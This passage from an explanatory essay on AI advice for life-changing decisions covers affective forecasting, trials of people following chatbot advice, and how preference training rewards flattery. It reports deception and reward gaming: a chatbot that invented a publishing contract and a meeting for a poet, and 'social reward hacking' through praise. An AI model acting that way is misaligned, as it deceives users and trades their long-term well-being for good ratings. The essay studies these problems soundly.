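| Michigan | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| California | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Suppose a man would rate his life at 6.5 if he stayed where he is and kept his present values, and at 6.8 if he moved to California and his values changed. Projection bias could lead him to expect only 5.2 in California, and an AI could correct that error. But the correct forecast would not settle whether he should want to become someone who cares less about his family. Paul suggests that people in such cases can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would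 become.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies this problem to AI, drawing on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. She used "opting" for a choice that changes the person, cannot be undone and leaves them aware of the life they did not choose. People can also drift into a new life through inertia, without facing the choice. Ji argues that an AI can estimate someone's chances of success but cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. A score or ranking may make the future look more certain than it is.

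This argument also counts against simply helping as asked. An AI that finds the man a flat, books a van and writes to his landlord in one afternoon could commit him to the move before he has really decided. Ji also describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that it had made up. He was worse off because it encouraged his hopes without questioning them.

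But most moves change people less than parenthood does, and the man can learn a good deal by spending a month in California first. Other people's reports are still useful, at least about loneliness, commuting and rent. He may also change if he stays in Michigan, so staying doesn't avoid the problem.

### What happens when people take an AI's advice

People may well follow an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

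Getting advice about a problem did not make people happier than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up, the difference was only −0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so they may simply have been more willing to make changes.

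These results do not show that the advice was useless, because everyone in the trial talked to an AI and there was no comparison with people who got no advice or asked a friend. Three weeks is also too short to judge a new career or a move. And the trial did not test an AI meant to correct people's forecasts, so it cannot show whether correcting them would help.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, more than 60 per cent of the time. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent followed the advice. These figures rely on self-reports, and another AI judged the stakes. Still, they suggest that openly advising the man to stay could influence him more than its place in the middle of the table implies. An AI should tell people how uncertain it is if they follow its advice this readily.

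In the same trial, 77.7 per cent of people followed the advice of models that had access to their personal details, compared with 73.6 per cent for models that did not. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and the third's received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in. After the first session, people with the personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice than those with the one without memory.

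Personal information cannot fully explain this, because the chatbot with summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the two personalised chatbots also had different instructions. Over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to take advice and felt closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew at about the same rate with or without personalisation, so repeated use seems to matter more than how much personal information the chatbot has.

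By the end, people in two groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been at the start, but those whose chatbot used the survey were not. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot show that talking to one caused the drop. But the chatbots were assigned at random, and people in the survey group ended up significantly more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot remembered nothing. The difference for friends was not quite significant.

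This matters for forecasting because other people are a source of evidence. If the man has a cousin who moved to California and came back, talking to her might tell him more than another evening with the AI. However, the AI's advice may be better than what he would find online. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall, including for effectiveness and warmth, but they did not assess what happened to people who took it.

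### Why training can favour agreement

An AI may also defer to the man because its training rewarded answers that people like hearing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

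P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the score that training assigns to each answer. The model then learns to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, if training works perfectly,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where a smaller β lets training change the model more.

In an invented example, answer A congratulates the man on his plan and answer B asks whether he will miss his friends. People prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A after training are about 58 to 1. The model therefore congratulates him 98 per cent of the time, although people preferred the question in 40 per cent of comparisons. Other kinds of training can offset this effect.

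The people comparing the answers can't know how the move will turn out. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, meaning it is hard to tell which earlier step produced a later result. If the man is unhappy two years after moving, the cause could be the AI's answer, a bad landlord or a divorce. An immediate rating is easy to collect and clearly applies to one answer, so developers train on immediate ratings. Anderson and colleagues note that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

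*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger called "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues, such as praise, to obtain short-term rewards like good ratings or longer conversations while harming the user's long-term well-being. A model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it, because flattery gets good ratings. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them more, although the researchers did not deliberately vary flattery.

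Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that reflect longer-term outcomes, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering sympathy without automatically agreeing. The second is to train another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to follow up with people weeks or months later and favour the conversations that led to less regret.

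Later reports have their own problems. If the man says he regrets moving, he is comparing California with a life in Michigan that he never had, so his regret depends partly on another forecast. A model trained on later satisfaction could also score well by talking people out of anything risky, or by persuading them to want things easier to get.

### What researchers propose and what developers' rules say

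Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. The user would also pick a role for the AI. A "concierge" would do what the user asked, a "collaborator" would think the plan through with them, and a "coach" would challenge them. The AI would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role at any time.

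Letting a user choose a coach is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because he has asked for the interference. Anderson and colleagues admit that the answer is incomplete, since the default setting and the names of the roles can still steer people. Choosing the coach also involves an affective forecast. A calm user may not foresee how unwelcome criticism will feel when he is excited about a plan. If he can switch the coach off as soon as it disagrees with him, it may not help when he needs it most. If he can't, the AI overrides what he wants now because of what he wanted earlier, as Ulysses' crew did when they kept him tied to the mast.

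Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training on immediate preferences overlooks how repeated use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. They want developers to consider long-term well-being in training generally, whereas Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary mode in place. Denton and colleagues base their argument on a review of other research and do not claim that training is the only cause of the harms they describe. Their review gives a reason to measure long-term effects, but it does not show that an AI trained with long-term well-being in mind would advise the man better.

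In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They emphasise who chooses the goal, distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help them meet their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. On their view, the man should be free to choose an AI that follows his instructions without comment.

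AI companies' published rules mostly favour advice over control. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Claude should respect users' right to make their own life decisions, though it may voice concerns before doing as they ask. It should consider their long-term wellbeing but avoid flattery, moralising and paternalism. It should also volunteer information they would probably want, and it must not manipulate them against their own interests. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job.

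Under these rules, Claude could ask the man a question, tell him how others fared or advise him openly, but it could not leave out the best neighbourhoods to discourage him. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, though, so Claude must decide how strong the evidence should be before it questions his forecast. They also acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

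OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, take a similar position. When it published the February 2025 version, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. That version also allows a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists respect for users' freedom among the things the rules are meant to define. Under both companies' rules, the model can disagree with the man, but he normally decides whether to move.

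### Scale, dependence and commercial motives

A friend who is too gloomy about moving can mislead only a few people, and other friends may disagree with her. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people use AI systems each month, and a popular model may give many of them the same mistaken advice. Even rare errors can affect many people. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, 22 of 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful response if the researchers had not filtered the model's answers. The same share of 100 million users would be about 960,000 people.

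Mistaken advice could also prevent people from finding out that it was wrong. If an AI talked most people out of moving, nobody would learn how satisfied they would have been if they had moved. Those who moved anyway would be unusually determined, so their reports might not apply to anyone else. However, an AI that helps millions of people act on exaggerated forecasts also spreads a mistake, so its scale is not a reason simply to defer.

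People who consult an AI about every choice may get less practice at forecasting for themselves. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI at first raised productivity, but the specialists' expertise gradually declined. Skill at forecasting one's own feelings might decline in the same way, though the study did not test this. Askell and colleagues accept the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The man may be happy never to learn how to write a letter to a landlord, but he may not want to depend on help to decide where to live. An AI could reduce this risk by asking for his own forecast before giving him any evidence, and by keeping a record that he can check a year later.

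Companies may also profit more from one answer than another. A company that earns money from usage gains if the man keeps talking to its AI about California for months, and one that takes a commission from removal firms gains if he moves. Either could present its interest as concern for his well-being. Anderson and colleagues would require companies that sell a well-being mode to disclose what they train it for and how they test it. Disclosure would help mainly if outsiders could check it, because the man can't tell from a single conversation whether the AI has left something out.

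Even a company with no such interest has to decide what counts as well-being. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, criticises Anthropic's constitution for relying on the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, especially individual autonomy. A man who believes sons should live near their ageing parents might reject a standard that counts only his own satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues also want a well-being mode to consider harm to other people, which could include his parents. But if the AI gives their interests much weight, it is no longer correcting his forecast for his own good.

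Letting users define well-being for themselves avoids some of the disagreement over what it means. But Kirk and colleagues point out that long relationships with an AI can change what people want, so a user's definition may come to reflect the AI's influence. A user who is considering a move could write down what he hopes to gain from it before he discusses it with the AI, and compare that with what he says he wants several weeks later. If the two differ, he would have a reason to ask what changed his mind, though the difference would not prove that the AI had manipulated him, because he may have learned something.
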